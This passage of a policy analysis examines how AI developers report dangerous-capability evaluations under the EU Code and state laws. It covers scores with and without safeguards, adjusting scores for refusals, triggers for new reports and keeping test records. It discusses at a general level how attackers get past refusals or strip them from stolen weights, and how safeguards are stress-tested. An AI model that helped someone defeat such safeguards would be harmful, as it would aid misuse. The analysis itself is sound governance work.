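They also recommend reporting a curve of scores at different budgets instead of a single number. The curve is the best replacement for a long description of computing effort, since readers can see whether it has flattened. However, it only covers the kinds of effort the developer tried. A flat curve for a model without tools doesn't show how the same model would score with a search engine.

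Elicitation can also make a score too high, which is why the practice questions in the table matter. A team that adjusts its prompts on the questions it uses for the final score may fit the prompts to those questions. The international network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final test. With 200 virology questions, that might leave 46 for the final score, and the margin of error around 63% would double from about 7 points to 14. For a small test, writing some extra practice questions is probably better.

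### Misusers and trade secrets

A developer could reasonably object to publishing some details of successful elicitation, because they would help people misuse the model. A prompt that reliably gets round refusals, or a dataset that makes a model better at a dangerous task, could save an attacker weeks of work. Wallace and colleagues faced an extreme form of this problem, because they had deliberately trained a model for harm and anyone could download the original. They published the general methods, the assumed budget and the results, but withheld the trained model. They judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the risk at that level of detail.

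The same division works for the minimum list. The number of attempts, the token limit, the staff time and the stopping rule help a regulator far more than they help an attacker, who gains little from knowing that two people worked for nine days. A rising curve suggests that more effort would produce a more dangerous result, but AISI has already published that general finding. Only the exact prompts, the training data and perhaps some specialised tools need to stay private, and the list includes none of them.

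Trade secrets are a somewhat better objection. A company's supporting software may be valuable, and its token budgets could give rivals a hint about its costs. In the EU, this doesn't justify withholding these details from the AI Office, which must treat Model Reports as confidential and receives them unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The developer can remove sensitive commercial information from any public summary.

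The state laws handle secrets differently because the report is public. A developer may redact them if it describes, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. New York has the same rule as California (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, 2026). But a developer only has to explain what it redacts, and none of the three states expressly asks for elicitation details, so a company can leave them out of the first draft without giving a reason.

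## Reporting results before and after safeguards

A test score also depends on whether the model's safeguards were on. An evaluation report therefore has to give separate results for what the model can do and what a user can get from the released product.

### Two models that both score 18%

Suppose a helpful-only version solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and the released version refuses 70% of the tasks but is otherwise unchanged. If it refuses easy and hard tasks equally often, it solves 60% of the 30% it attempts, so its measured score is 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%.

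A reader who sees only the 18% would probably conclude that the model is bad at hacking. If the developer's threshold for stronger safeguards were 50%, the model would seem to be far below it. But a much weaker model that never refuses could also score 18%. The difference between the two appears when someone gets past the refusals, or steals the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and trains the refusals away:

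| Who is using the model | Strong model that refuses 70% of tasks | Weak model that never refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 18% | 18% |
| Attacker who gets past half of the refusals | 39% | 18% |
| Thief who removes the refusals | 60% | 18% |

For the attacker, the strong model attempts 65% of the tasks and solves 60% of those, or 39% of all tasks. Its developer needs good protection against theft and thorough tests of the refusals, while the weak model's developer needs much less of both.

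Publishing the refusal rate next to the 18% score with safeguards would help, but readers still couldn't reliably work out the 60% score without safeguards, because models don't refuse at random. At a 70% refusal rate, for example, this model would score 0% if it refused every task it could have solved. It would score 30% if it refused all the tasks it would have failed and half of those it could have solved.

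### Correcting a score for refusals

Developers without a helpful-only result can correct a model's score for refusals. For example, if a model solves 18% of tasks and refuses 70%, leaving out the refused tasks raises its score to 18 ÷ 30 = 60%. This is accurate only if the model would have done equally well on the tasks it refused. A more cautious method counts every refusal as a success, which gives 18 + 70 = 88%.

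OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the cautious method for four biology tests. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, the correction raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90.00%, moving it above the 80% threshold. These percentages correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, which the correction counts as right. Leaving those 16 out would give 38 ÷ 44, or about 86%, also above the threshold. On the other three tests, the correction did not change whether Astra exceeded the threshold.

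Under the cautious method, a model that refuses more gets a higher score. If the fictional developer trained its model to refuse 90% of the hacking tasks instead of 70%, the measured score would fall from 18% to 6% and the corrected score would rise from 88% to 96%, though the model's ability would still be 60%. Something similar seems to have happened with Astra, which refused more often than earlier models on some of the tests. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training, not to greater ability. A corrected score is useful as an upper limit but poor for tracking progress from one model to the next.

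### What the EU Code requires

Several clauses of the EU Code together come close to requiring scores both with and without safeguards, though no single clause requires both.

Measure 7.3(1)(d)(ii) requires the Model Report to compare the systemic risks with safeguards in place and "with the model fully elicited". The natural reading is that the fully elicited model has no safeguards, although the clause doesn't expressly say so. The comparison would otherwise have little point, and Samwald and colleagues define "model" to include versions with few or no safeguards. A bigger weakness is that the developer has to compare only risks, which it may express in words, so it might comply by writing "critical without safeguards, moderate with them". The separate duty to compare evaluation scores across model versions partly fixes this, since a developer that tested both versions of the hacking model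 would have to report both scores, 60% and 18%.

The description of versions under Measure 7.1(3) matters most when customers get different safeguards. OpenAI gives some users fuller access to Astra's hacking abilities for defensive work, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that its cyber results reflect this access and not the default product. Without that note, a reader might think that every subscriber could get the same results. The Model Report for a product like this needs to cover what users can get at each level of access.

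Testers also need a suitable version of the model to measure its score without safeguards, so Appendix 3.4 includes access to the least-safeguarded version where appropriate. Outside evaluators who test the model before release are entitled to adequate access too. After release, Measure 3.5 requires the developer to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version and its least-safeguarded counterpart. The developer may give fewer evaluators access to the counterpart and set stricter security conditions for it. It doesn't have to provide this access for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

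Appendix 3.3 covers tests of the safeguards themselves. The more a developer relies on a safeguard when it decides that a risk is acceptable, the more broadly and deeply it must test that safeguard. With a threshold of 50%, the strong hacking model is acceptable only because of its safeguards, so they need extensive testing. The tests must include deliberate attacks, such as attempts to talk the model out of refusing or to remove the refusals through further training. Developers have to take three things into account:

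- how far the safeguards work as planned
- how far people have got round them, disabled them or undermined them
- how likely the safeguards are to become more or less effective in future.

Running the original hacking tasks on the released version wouldn't satisfy this appendix, because the 18% result only covers what happens when people ask plainly. The 39% result is much closer to what the AI Office needs, but it depends on the attackers' skill and how much time they had. A developer should report those conditions with the result, as it should for a capability test.

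The AI Office receives all of this information, but the public may see much less. When the Code requires a published summary of a Model Report, the summary only has to describe the results and safeguards at a high level.

### State summaries

The state laws don't require both figures. Under California's SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe, as separate topics, how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it uses outsiders to check whether those safeguards work. But the summaries in the transparency report needn't separate capabilities from safeguards. A developer could report only the 18%, or write that the risk was acceptable "with our safeguards" and give no score.

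The best argument for requiring both comes from California's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Someone can steal a stored model, and the 18% doesn't measure what a thief could do with it. Assessing only the released product therefore seems to leave out part of the risk the law defines. However, if the developer hasn't committed to a test without safeguards in its framework, the attorney general would have difficulty demanding the result.

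### How OpenAI moved from paired ratings to two reports

OpenAI once promised to rate every model with and without safeguards. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described a scorecard for four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each risk would get a "pre-mitigation" and a "post-mitigation" rating, from low to critical. OpenAI would run the same evaluations on versions with and without safeguards, including some versions without safeguards that it had fine-tuned for a particular misuse.

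If a model's pre-mitigation rating was "high", OpenAI had to strengthen its security against theft, because a thief might get the model without its safeguards. OpenAI could release the model only if its post-mitigation rating was "medium" or below. In the hacking example, the 60% would determine how well the company had to guard the weights, and the 18% would count towards the release decision.

OpenAI abandoned this system in April 2025. The change log in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model as a "flawed approach". This criticism is right, because a standard set of questions doesn't test whether a safeguard withstands someone who is trying to defeat it. The new version replaced the paired ratings with two internal documents:

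- A Capabilities Report gives the results of tests that should use a version with almost no refusals. It replaced the scorecard, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.
- A Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and any limitations.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and advises the company's leadership on whether to release the model. OpenAI says this arrangement is similar to Anthropic's.

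The new system is better for testing safeguards, but it makes the final judgement harder to check. Under the old rules, a model needed a rating of "medium" or below. Now its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls this standard very vague and points out that the phrase would suit any level of danger. The old ratings also used vague words, such as "meaningfully improved assistance", but they described a testable outcome.

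Under the new system, the public gets the capability results and a summary of the internal Safeguards Report, as in the Astra system card. SecureBio tested a helpful-only version, another pre-release version and two safeguarded set-ups, and the card identifies which version produced its main scores, as it should. The card reports safeguard results separately. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber-related attempts to get past its refusals, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Readers can't combine these results with the capability scores because they come from different test sets.

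Even 91.5% is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries an attacker gets. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made twenty would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, though the product also has filters and account bans that could stop the attacker earlier. For another set of attacks, OpenAI more usefully reported how the model's success rate changed with the number of attempts.

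The biology tests seem to depart from the framework's wording. OpenAI had promised to measure capabilities on a version with a "negligible" rate of refusals, but Astra refused or only partly answered at least 16 of the 60 laboratory questions. OpenAI used helpful-only versions in tests for its higher danger threshold, Critical, but for the lower one, High, it corrected the scores instead. The choice did not affect the decision, since OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology anyway, though it could have mattered for a model nearer the threshold.

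This system may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate Frontier Governance Framework and uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. It is therefore unclear whether a state attorney general could enforce the promise to write two reports.

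### Objections to reporting a score without safeguards

A developer might not have a helpful-only version. Appendix 3.4 mentions one only "if it exists", so that clause alone doesn't require developers to make one. But testers must match likely attackers. If those attackers could remove the model's refusals through further training, the developer should probably do so too, which would produce something very like a helpful-only version. Storing such a version creates another risk, because anyone who stole it would have no refusals to remove. The Code tells developers to consider this risk and secure the evaluations accordingly.

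A helpful-only version can also be worse at the task. The extra training that removes refusals may damage other skills, and a developer may put less work into a version it will never sell. Astra's results are mixed. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. On a test of predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.42. The helpful-only version also did better on a third test, about the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. These gaps are small and could be chance. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a helpful-only score is the maximum. It can test both versions and use the higher score, as OpenAI did for the protein test.

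The remaining objection is that anyone who sees a score of 60% without safeguards next to 18% with them learns how much they could gain by defeating the refusals or stealing the weights. This worry applies only to public reports, and OpenAI has already announced publicly that Astra reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. It published many of the scores but withheld the names of the vulnerable products, how the attacks worked, and its detailed biological scenarios. A developer that still wants to keep the 60% private could at least add "with safeguards on; the model refused 70% of the tasks" to the 18%, so that readers know the low score doesn't show a weak model.

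## Which model changes require a new report

A report describes a model at one moment, even if it gives every score with and without safeguards. In the virology example, the developer turned on a search tool in August but did not update its June system card. The three states require a new report when a developer releases a new or "substantially modified" model. The EU Code requires an update when the developer's reasons for treating the model as safe may no longer hold.

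### What counts as deploying a new model

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The number of customers doesn't matter, so a paid preview for ten companies is a deployment.

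The definition excludes access given primarily for developing or evaluating the model, so sending a model to an outside laboratory for biology tests is not a deployment. A public beta is harder to classify because the company collects feedback, but most of the users are there to get work done. An invitation-only trial with twenty people who file bug reports fits the exception fairly well, but a free app with a million users doesn't, even if the company calls it a test.

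SB 53 doesn't define a "new" model, which matters mostly for variants. If a coding variant counts as a new model, the developer must produce a report however little it differs from the original, but if it counts as a version of an existing model, a report is required only if the modification is substantial. Giving the variant its own name probably makes it look new, but the statute doesn't mention names.

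### How later training brings a model under the law

The threshold of 10^26 operations is cumulative. It covers the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies afterwards. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training rewards its successes.)

Suppose a company trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and releases it. This isn't a frontier model, so the company doesn't have to publish a report. The company then adds 3×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, which would take about 35 days on the ten thousand chips from the earlier example. Neither run would have reached the threshold alone, but the total is now 1.1×10^26, which makes the improved model a frontier model. The company must publish a transparency report when it releases the improved model, even if customers think of the release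 as a routine update.

Once a model is over the threshold, any model the developer makes by training it further is too. If a developer uses only 10^24 operations to fine-tune a coding variant from a model trained with 2×10^26, the variant's total is 2.01×10^26. Operations used to reason about a user's question don't add to the total, because the rule counts only training.

The rule can produce odd results. A company could make two variants from the same base of 8×10^25 operations, with 1.5×10^25 operations of extra training each. Each variant would total 9.5×10^25 and need no report, although the company used 1.1×10^26 in all. If a different company downloads the base model and adds 3×10^25 operations, the result is a frontier model, but it may have no "frontier developer". SB 53 reserves that term for someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold,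 and the second company has used less than a third of it. The text also supports the opposite reading, and the attorney general could argue that the first company's training counts toward the second's total because the threshold includes the original run.

Outsiders usually can't do this arithmetic, because they don't know how much computing a developer used. When the California Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that the law covers a model. The review could eventually make the threshold easier to check, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether a change to a covered model is substantial.

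### Who decides what "substantially modified" means

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Section 22757.12(a)(6) requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they don't have to publish how they determine this.

A developer's test probably doesn't settle whether a change requires a new report. The duty to report depends on whether the model is substantially modified, and the framework only has to describe how the developer decides that. A court could find that a change was substantial even if the developer's test did not classify it that way. Still, the attorney general would have a much easier case against a developer that ignored its own test, because failing to follow a published framework is itself a violation.

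Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains an actual test. Google carries out a full assessment before a frontier model's first external release, though it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It treats a later version as substantially modified if two conditions hold:

- the version has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance
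- Google believes the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks.

Google checks for such increases when it finishes a round of post-training, the work that turns a raw model into a usable one. It looks at the model's size, origins, kinds of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks, and may also run quick tests for dangerous capabilities. It compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, which is a good baseline because a series of small gains will eventually show up as a large one.

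Google's test gives no figure for "meaningful" or "material". Both conditions concern capability, so removing a filter from an otherwise unchanged model wouldn't meet them. Because the checks follow post-training, adding a search tool might not prompt a check. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team welcomes the clearer account of when Google reassesses new versions, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

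Other companies have published less. In May, OpenAI (2026) presented its Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how it meets the Californian and European rules. The framework lists reasons for updating a report, but OpenAI applies them only to models subject to the EU's AI Act and gives no separate test for California's phrase. Because OpenAI treats the Model Report and the transparency report as the same document, it could reasonably argue that the same triggers apply to both when a model is sold in Europe, though the argument is weak for models that aren't sold there.

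xAI (2025) stated that its first framework for California complied with SB 53, but the framework has no test for substantial modification. The replacement from xAI (2026) promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. It adds that xAI "may" run smaller evaluations at certain points, which "may include" the release of an updated model. A company can't easily break a promise with two "mays" in it. It is hard to see how this satisfies section 22757.12(a)(6), since it doesn't explain how xAI decides.

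When Anthropic announced its separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, it also urged Congress to require developers to update system cards "if models are substantially modified", but it did not propose a definition of substantial modification. Developers' frameworks can be vague too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority.

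The New York State Senate copied California's trigger, its definition of "deploy" and its cumulative threshold. But New York's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer decides which model changes require a new report, so a framework without a test for this will be harder to defend there from January 2027. Illinois has the same trigger, but it won't itself require developers to publish a test until its framework duty starts in 2028.

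There is a decent case for letting developers decide which changes require a new report. They adjust their products constantly, and a statute that required a report after, say, a five-point gain on a named benchmark would soon be useless. But without choosing any numbers, the legislature could have required that changes be measured against the last reported version and stated that weaker safeguards count as a change.

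### When the safety case no longer holds

Measure 7.6 of the EU Code starts from the justification in the Model Report. A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the model's risks. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions under which the developer expected its justification to fail has come about.
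2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed or will change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing per answer.
3. People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
5. New developments, such as much better ways of testing models, suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

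The August change in the virology example combined a search tool with longer reasoning, and the Code lists both kinds of change. The developer could not successfully argue that it had left a wide safety margin and that its justification still held, because the model scored 63% under similar conditions, above the 60% threshold.

The state triggers depend on a release, so incidents and better test methods don't set them off. If researchers discover in October that a better prompt raises a model's score by 20 points, September's report is wrong even though the model hasn't changed. The EU Code requires an update, but in California the developer would not need to publish a new transparency report until it deployed something.

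For a deliberate change, the developer must finish the updated report and the full risk assessment underlying it before the change reaches the market. For updates on other grounds, it has a "reasonable amount of time", with no set number of days. The developer must give the AI Office access within five business days of approving the update. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the complete version up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report with its justification without delay. The AI Office may therefore see the pre-release test results about three weeks after customers see the product.

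Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the developer updated the report. This makes unreported changes much easier to detect, because the AI Office can compare two versions instead of searching a long document for differences.

A signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip this if:

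- the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed since the last report
- it will release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

These exceptions apply only to the six-monthly update. A developer that plans to launch a better model in three weeks must still report a change that undermines its case for the current one. The one-month exception has a small flaw, because the Code has no rule for what happens if the better model launches late.

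OpenAI's public wording is slightly looser than the Code's. OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" its reports every six months, while the Code requires it to update them. OpenAI also makes an exception if capabilities haven't "materially" changed, while the Code's exception applies only if they haven't changed at all. OpenAI signed the Code, so the AI Office can presumably hold it to the stricter version.

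### Can risk grow through many small steps?

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a developer do less for a model that resembles an earlier one. It needn't hire outside evaluators for the risk in question, for example, or publish a summary of the report. The earlier model has to be a "safe reference model", which means:

- it completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report, or it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025
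- the developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards
- there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then not create a materially different scenario of harm or have any known feature that materially increases the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model on suitable quick benchmarks, allowing for a negligible margin of error and minor gains that add no material risk. Developers make this comparison separately for each risk, so a coding variant could qualify for biology but not for cyber offence.

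If a developer could compare each model only with the one before it, small gains could add up to a large one without a new full assessment. For example, model A might score 40% on a hacking benchmark in a full assessment, and its developer might treat gains of up to three points as minor. If each later release scored two points higher than the last, the tenth release after A would score 60%, and nobody would have fully assessed any model since A.

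The rule on reference models seems to prevent this. The developer used the exemption for B instead of assessing it in full, so B can't serve as a reference. The developer has to compare C with A, and that gap is four points, which exceeds the developer's own limit. It must therefore assess C in full, and C can then become the new reference. Risk can still grow under this rule, but only a little between full assessments.

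The wording of Appendix 2.2 suggests that B did not complete the full process, although a developer might argue that it did because the Code lets signatories rely on earlier work that is still valid. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the process for the model that relied on it, which implies that a model with exempted parts hasn't been through the whole process.

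The benchmarks are a weaker point because if A already scores 97%, a much more dangerous successor might score 98% and look like a minor improvement. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide enough safety margin, but it sets no limit for a "minor" gain. Developers could also keep making small changes to one model without ever calling it a new one. The six-monthly report is a useful backstop here, at least for the most capable models, because even a small gain in capability rules out the exception for unchanged models.

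California has no equivalent rule. A developer could compare each version with its immediate predecessor and conclude ten times in a row that the modification was not substantial. Google avoids this problem through the baseline it chose for its test, but it could choose a different one next year.

### Five changes to one model

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU Code releases a model in January, with complete reports for both regimes. The model took 2×10^26 operations to train. Over the year the company makes five changes:

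| Change | New transparency report in the states? | Updated Model Report in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| March: five times more computing per answer | Probably not, unless the developer's own test covers it | Yes, before launch, if abilities change materially |
| April: a tool for running code | Probably not, unless the developer's own test covers it | Yes, before launch, if abilities change materially |
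| May: a coding variant with 10^24 operations of extra training | Yes, if it is a new model or the change is substantial | Yes, before launch, if it undermines the safety case; a separate report if it is a new model |
| July: a looser biology filter | Probably not, if the developer's test looks only at capability | Yes, before launch, if the safety case relied on the filter |
| September: a stronger version for the company's own researchers | No | Perhaps, if it is a version of the same model |

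In March and April, the developer has a strong textual argument under the state laws. SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training, and the company has changed the product around the model without training anything. The attorney general could answer that a "version" of a model includes its tools and settings, and that a law about catastrophic risk should cover a change that doubles a hacking score. That might persuade a court, but adding a definition to the statute would be much safer than relying on a lawsuit.

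The July change may be the most dangerous of the five, because the model could already help with biology and the filter prevented it from doing so. None of the Code's five examples directly mentions weaker safeguards, but the general rule covers them, because a developer that called the risk acceptable because of a filter can't loosen the filter and keep the same justification.

The September version needs no transparency report because the company hasn't deployed it. (Reports on internal use are a separate matter.) In the EU, the answer depends on whether that version counts as a separate model. The Code treats a developer's own use as use, and one "model" can include several versions, among them the most advanced. If the September version is part of the January model, the developer may have to update that model's report within a reasonable time. If it is a separate model, no Model Report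 is due until it goes on the market. A company that wants to report less therefore has a reason to classify its internal version as a new model in the EU and its coding variant as an old one in California.

### Models that shipped without a report

Companies were already using such classifications in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. That March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it wasn't a frontier model. Under SB 53, neither label would determine whether a report is required. An experimental model that the public can use is probably deployed, and whether a model is a frontier model now depends on the number of operations used to train it, not on how it compares with the company's best product.

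Grok 4 was xAI's new flagship, so it didn't raise the question of whether a modified model needs a new report. Nolan (2025) reported in July that xAI had released it without a safety report, and xAI published a model card in August. At the end of September, in the week Newsom signed SB 53, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the company had breached a safety policy it had just published. A large developer that did this today would risk a penalty in California.

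Two 2026 releases look better on this point. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers a point release, including its single-agent and multi-agent modes. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with that model, but Fortune (2026) describes a dispute about whether the model needed extra safeguards, not about a missing report.

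Both models had new names, so outsiders could easily ask where the card was. But a company can lengthen the default reasoning time or loosen a filter without a new name or an announcement, and then nobody outside the company knows to ask for a report.

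## Keeping records good enough to repeat a test

A report only describes a test, so anyone who doubts the score needs the test's records to check it. Unless a rule forbids it, a developer may delete those records right after publishing the report. The legislatures of California and New York both passed bills that would have required developers to keep them, but neither state requires this today.

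### What a second team would need

In the earlier cyber example, a model took over a simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts. A good report would give that score and mention that the network had no defenders. Another team still couldn't repeat the test, because it wouldn't know what software the simulated machines ran or what the developer counted as a takeover. It would need at least the following:

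| What to keep | Why a second team needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | One product name can cover several saved copies that refuse different things |
| Prompts | Hints in the instructions can make the attack much easier |
| Tools and environment | A software update on the simulated network may close the hole the model used |
| Settings | Limits on tokens, time and reasoning effort affect the score |
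| Random seeds | These numbers start the model's random choices, so each run differs without them |
| Grading code | Two scripts can disagree about what counts as a full takeover |
| Raw transcripts | The full log of each attempt shows whether the two successes were real |
| Excluded runs | "2 of 10" may be what remained of 2 of 16 after the team threw out six failures |

Even with all eight items, the second team probably wouldn't see the same ten attempts. Large models run on many chips at once, and tiny rounding differences can change one word early in an attempt, which can then change the rest. A different result therefore doesn't prove that the first report was wrong. If the model's true success rate is 20%, ten new attempts will all fail about 11% of the time (0.8^10). Fourteen failures in a row would be better grounds for suspicion, because that would happen less than 5% of the time.

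A lot of checking doesn't require running the model. With the transcripts and the grading code, a regulator can grade the old answers again. In the virology test, this would reveal the 14 crashed runs, as well as any errors in the answer key and any refusals that the script counted as failures. A regulator needs a new run for other questions, such as whether a better prompt would have raised the score. Raw transcripts are probably the most valuable item in the table, because they remain useful when the model is no longer available.

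### The replication clause

California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. Developers would have had to record the specific tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep these records for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years.

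The original RAISE Act, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had almost the same clause as California's. It was slightly broader because it covered the tests in any assessment that the act or the developer's own safety protocol required. Developers had to keep the records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. A company that broke the rule risked a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one.

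The clause was weaker than it looks. It required enough detail to replicate the *procedure*, so a developer could delete the transcripts and argue that good instructions and a list of scores were sufficient. It also required developers to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible".

The clause also gave outsiders no right to see anything. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that "we also get to examine and replicate the safety test results". That seems too generous, because the phrase "third parties" only set how detailed the test records had to be, and no provision required the developer to give third parties those records. California's attorney general could have demanded the unredacted safety protocol and audit report, and the yearly auditor could have seen any unredacted material the audit needed. New York's attorney general would have had access to the protocol,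 but also had no express right to the test records.

The clause would still have been useful because it ensured that the evidence existed when someone with legal powers asked for it. A court may order a company to produce a log years later, which only works if the company has kept it.

### How New York lost it

SB 53, California's successor to the vetoed bill, has no replication clause. Hochul opened negotiations over the RAISE Act with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators won back several provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but not the replication clause, which has no equivalent in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the replacement for the original act.

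New York seems to have had a replication clause, on paper, for eight days. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, but she didn't sign the replacement until March 27, 2026.

No official appears to have given a public reason for dropping the clause in particular. The stated reasons concern the rewrite as a whole:

- Hochul's approval message, which Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote, objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".
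- The industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" in Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025).

Hochul's objection has some merit here, since a company can't tell from "sufficient detail" whether it must keep its transcripts. But the legislature could have fixed that with a list like the one above. The patchwork argument is also weak here, because one good set of records would serve every state.

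The most likely explanation is that the negotiators started from California's text, which didn't contain the clause, and spent their effort on other things. City & State's account of what the sponsors gained and lost doesn't mention the clause, and neither does the comparison in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* even describes the act's core transparency requirements as "largely intact", which is hard to accept because the act lost its only requirement to keep test records.

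### What developers have to keep now

| Rule | What the developer keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) and the original RAISE Act (replaced) | Test records detailed enough to replicate the procedure | While the model is available or deployed, plus 5 years |
| EU Code, Measure 10.1 | A detailed description of its evaluations, including results and strategies | At least 10 years after the model reaches the market |
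| EU Code, Measure 9.4 | Information about serious incidents | At least 5 years after the incident or the document, whichever is later |
| California, New York and Illinois | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | The unredacted audit report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years |

If a model leaves the market within five years, the EU's ten-year period for keeping records is longer than the old American one. But Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep only a "detailed description" of each evaluation, which the AI Office can request. A careful description might include every prompt and setting, but it doesn't have to include the code or the transcripts.

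The Code has a separate requirement that evaluations be reproducible. Samwald and colleagues define this as the ability to get consistent results with the same input data, computational techniques, code and conditions, so that other researchers can validate or reproduce them. In one respect this is stricter than the old replication clause, because it concerns results as well as procedure. A developer can show reproducibility in several ways:

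- an independent party reviews or reproduces the evaluation successfully
- the developer securely gives the AI Office adequate amounts of its test data, code, methods, environment and elicitation techniques
- the developer uses publicly available interfaces, standards and tools.

These are examples joined by "and/or", so a developer could rely on a successful peer review and never give the AI Office its code. The Code also sets no period for keeping the code or the environment, so a test that is reproducible when the developer runs it may be impossible to repeat three years later. The lighter tests that developers run during training needn't be reproducible, although Measure 10.1 seems to require a description of them.

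The AI Office's right to request more random samples partly fills the gap. A signatory that has deleted its transcripts can't supply them without running the test again, so a prudent company will keep them, though the Code doesn't specify how long. For serious incidents, Samwald and colleagues explain that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of the problem, so the company should start tracking it beforehand. The same reasoning applies to test logs, though they don't extend it that far.

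California's SB 53 requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to keep the redacted information for five years. The rule perversely favors companies that write less, because a company that writes a detailed account of its prompts and redacts it must keep the account, while one that never mentions its prompts has redacted nothing and can delete them. The fictional transparency report, with its four vague sentences, therefore creates no duty to keep any records. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

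### A regulator doubts a score

Suppose the virology developer releases its model in June 2027 and reports the 63% score to the AI Office and in its transparency report. A year later, a university gets 75% from the same model on a similar test. Regulators suspect the original test was faulty, but the developer has already withdrawn the model and now sells a newer one.

The AI Office is in the best position. It already has five random transcripts and can ask for more, along with the detailed description of the test. A random sample of 42 transcripts would give it about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the crashes. With all 200, it could re-mark the whole test. To run the test again, it would also need the questions, code, search tool and helpful-only version of the model. The Commission can demand access to a model, but the Code doesn't require developers to keep a withdrawn model in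 working order. The AI Office could probably check the marking, but it could repeat the test only if the developer had chosen to keep everything.

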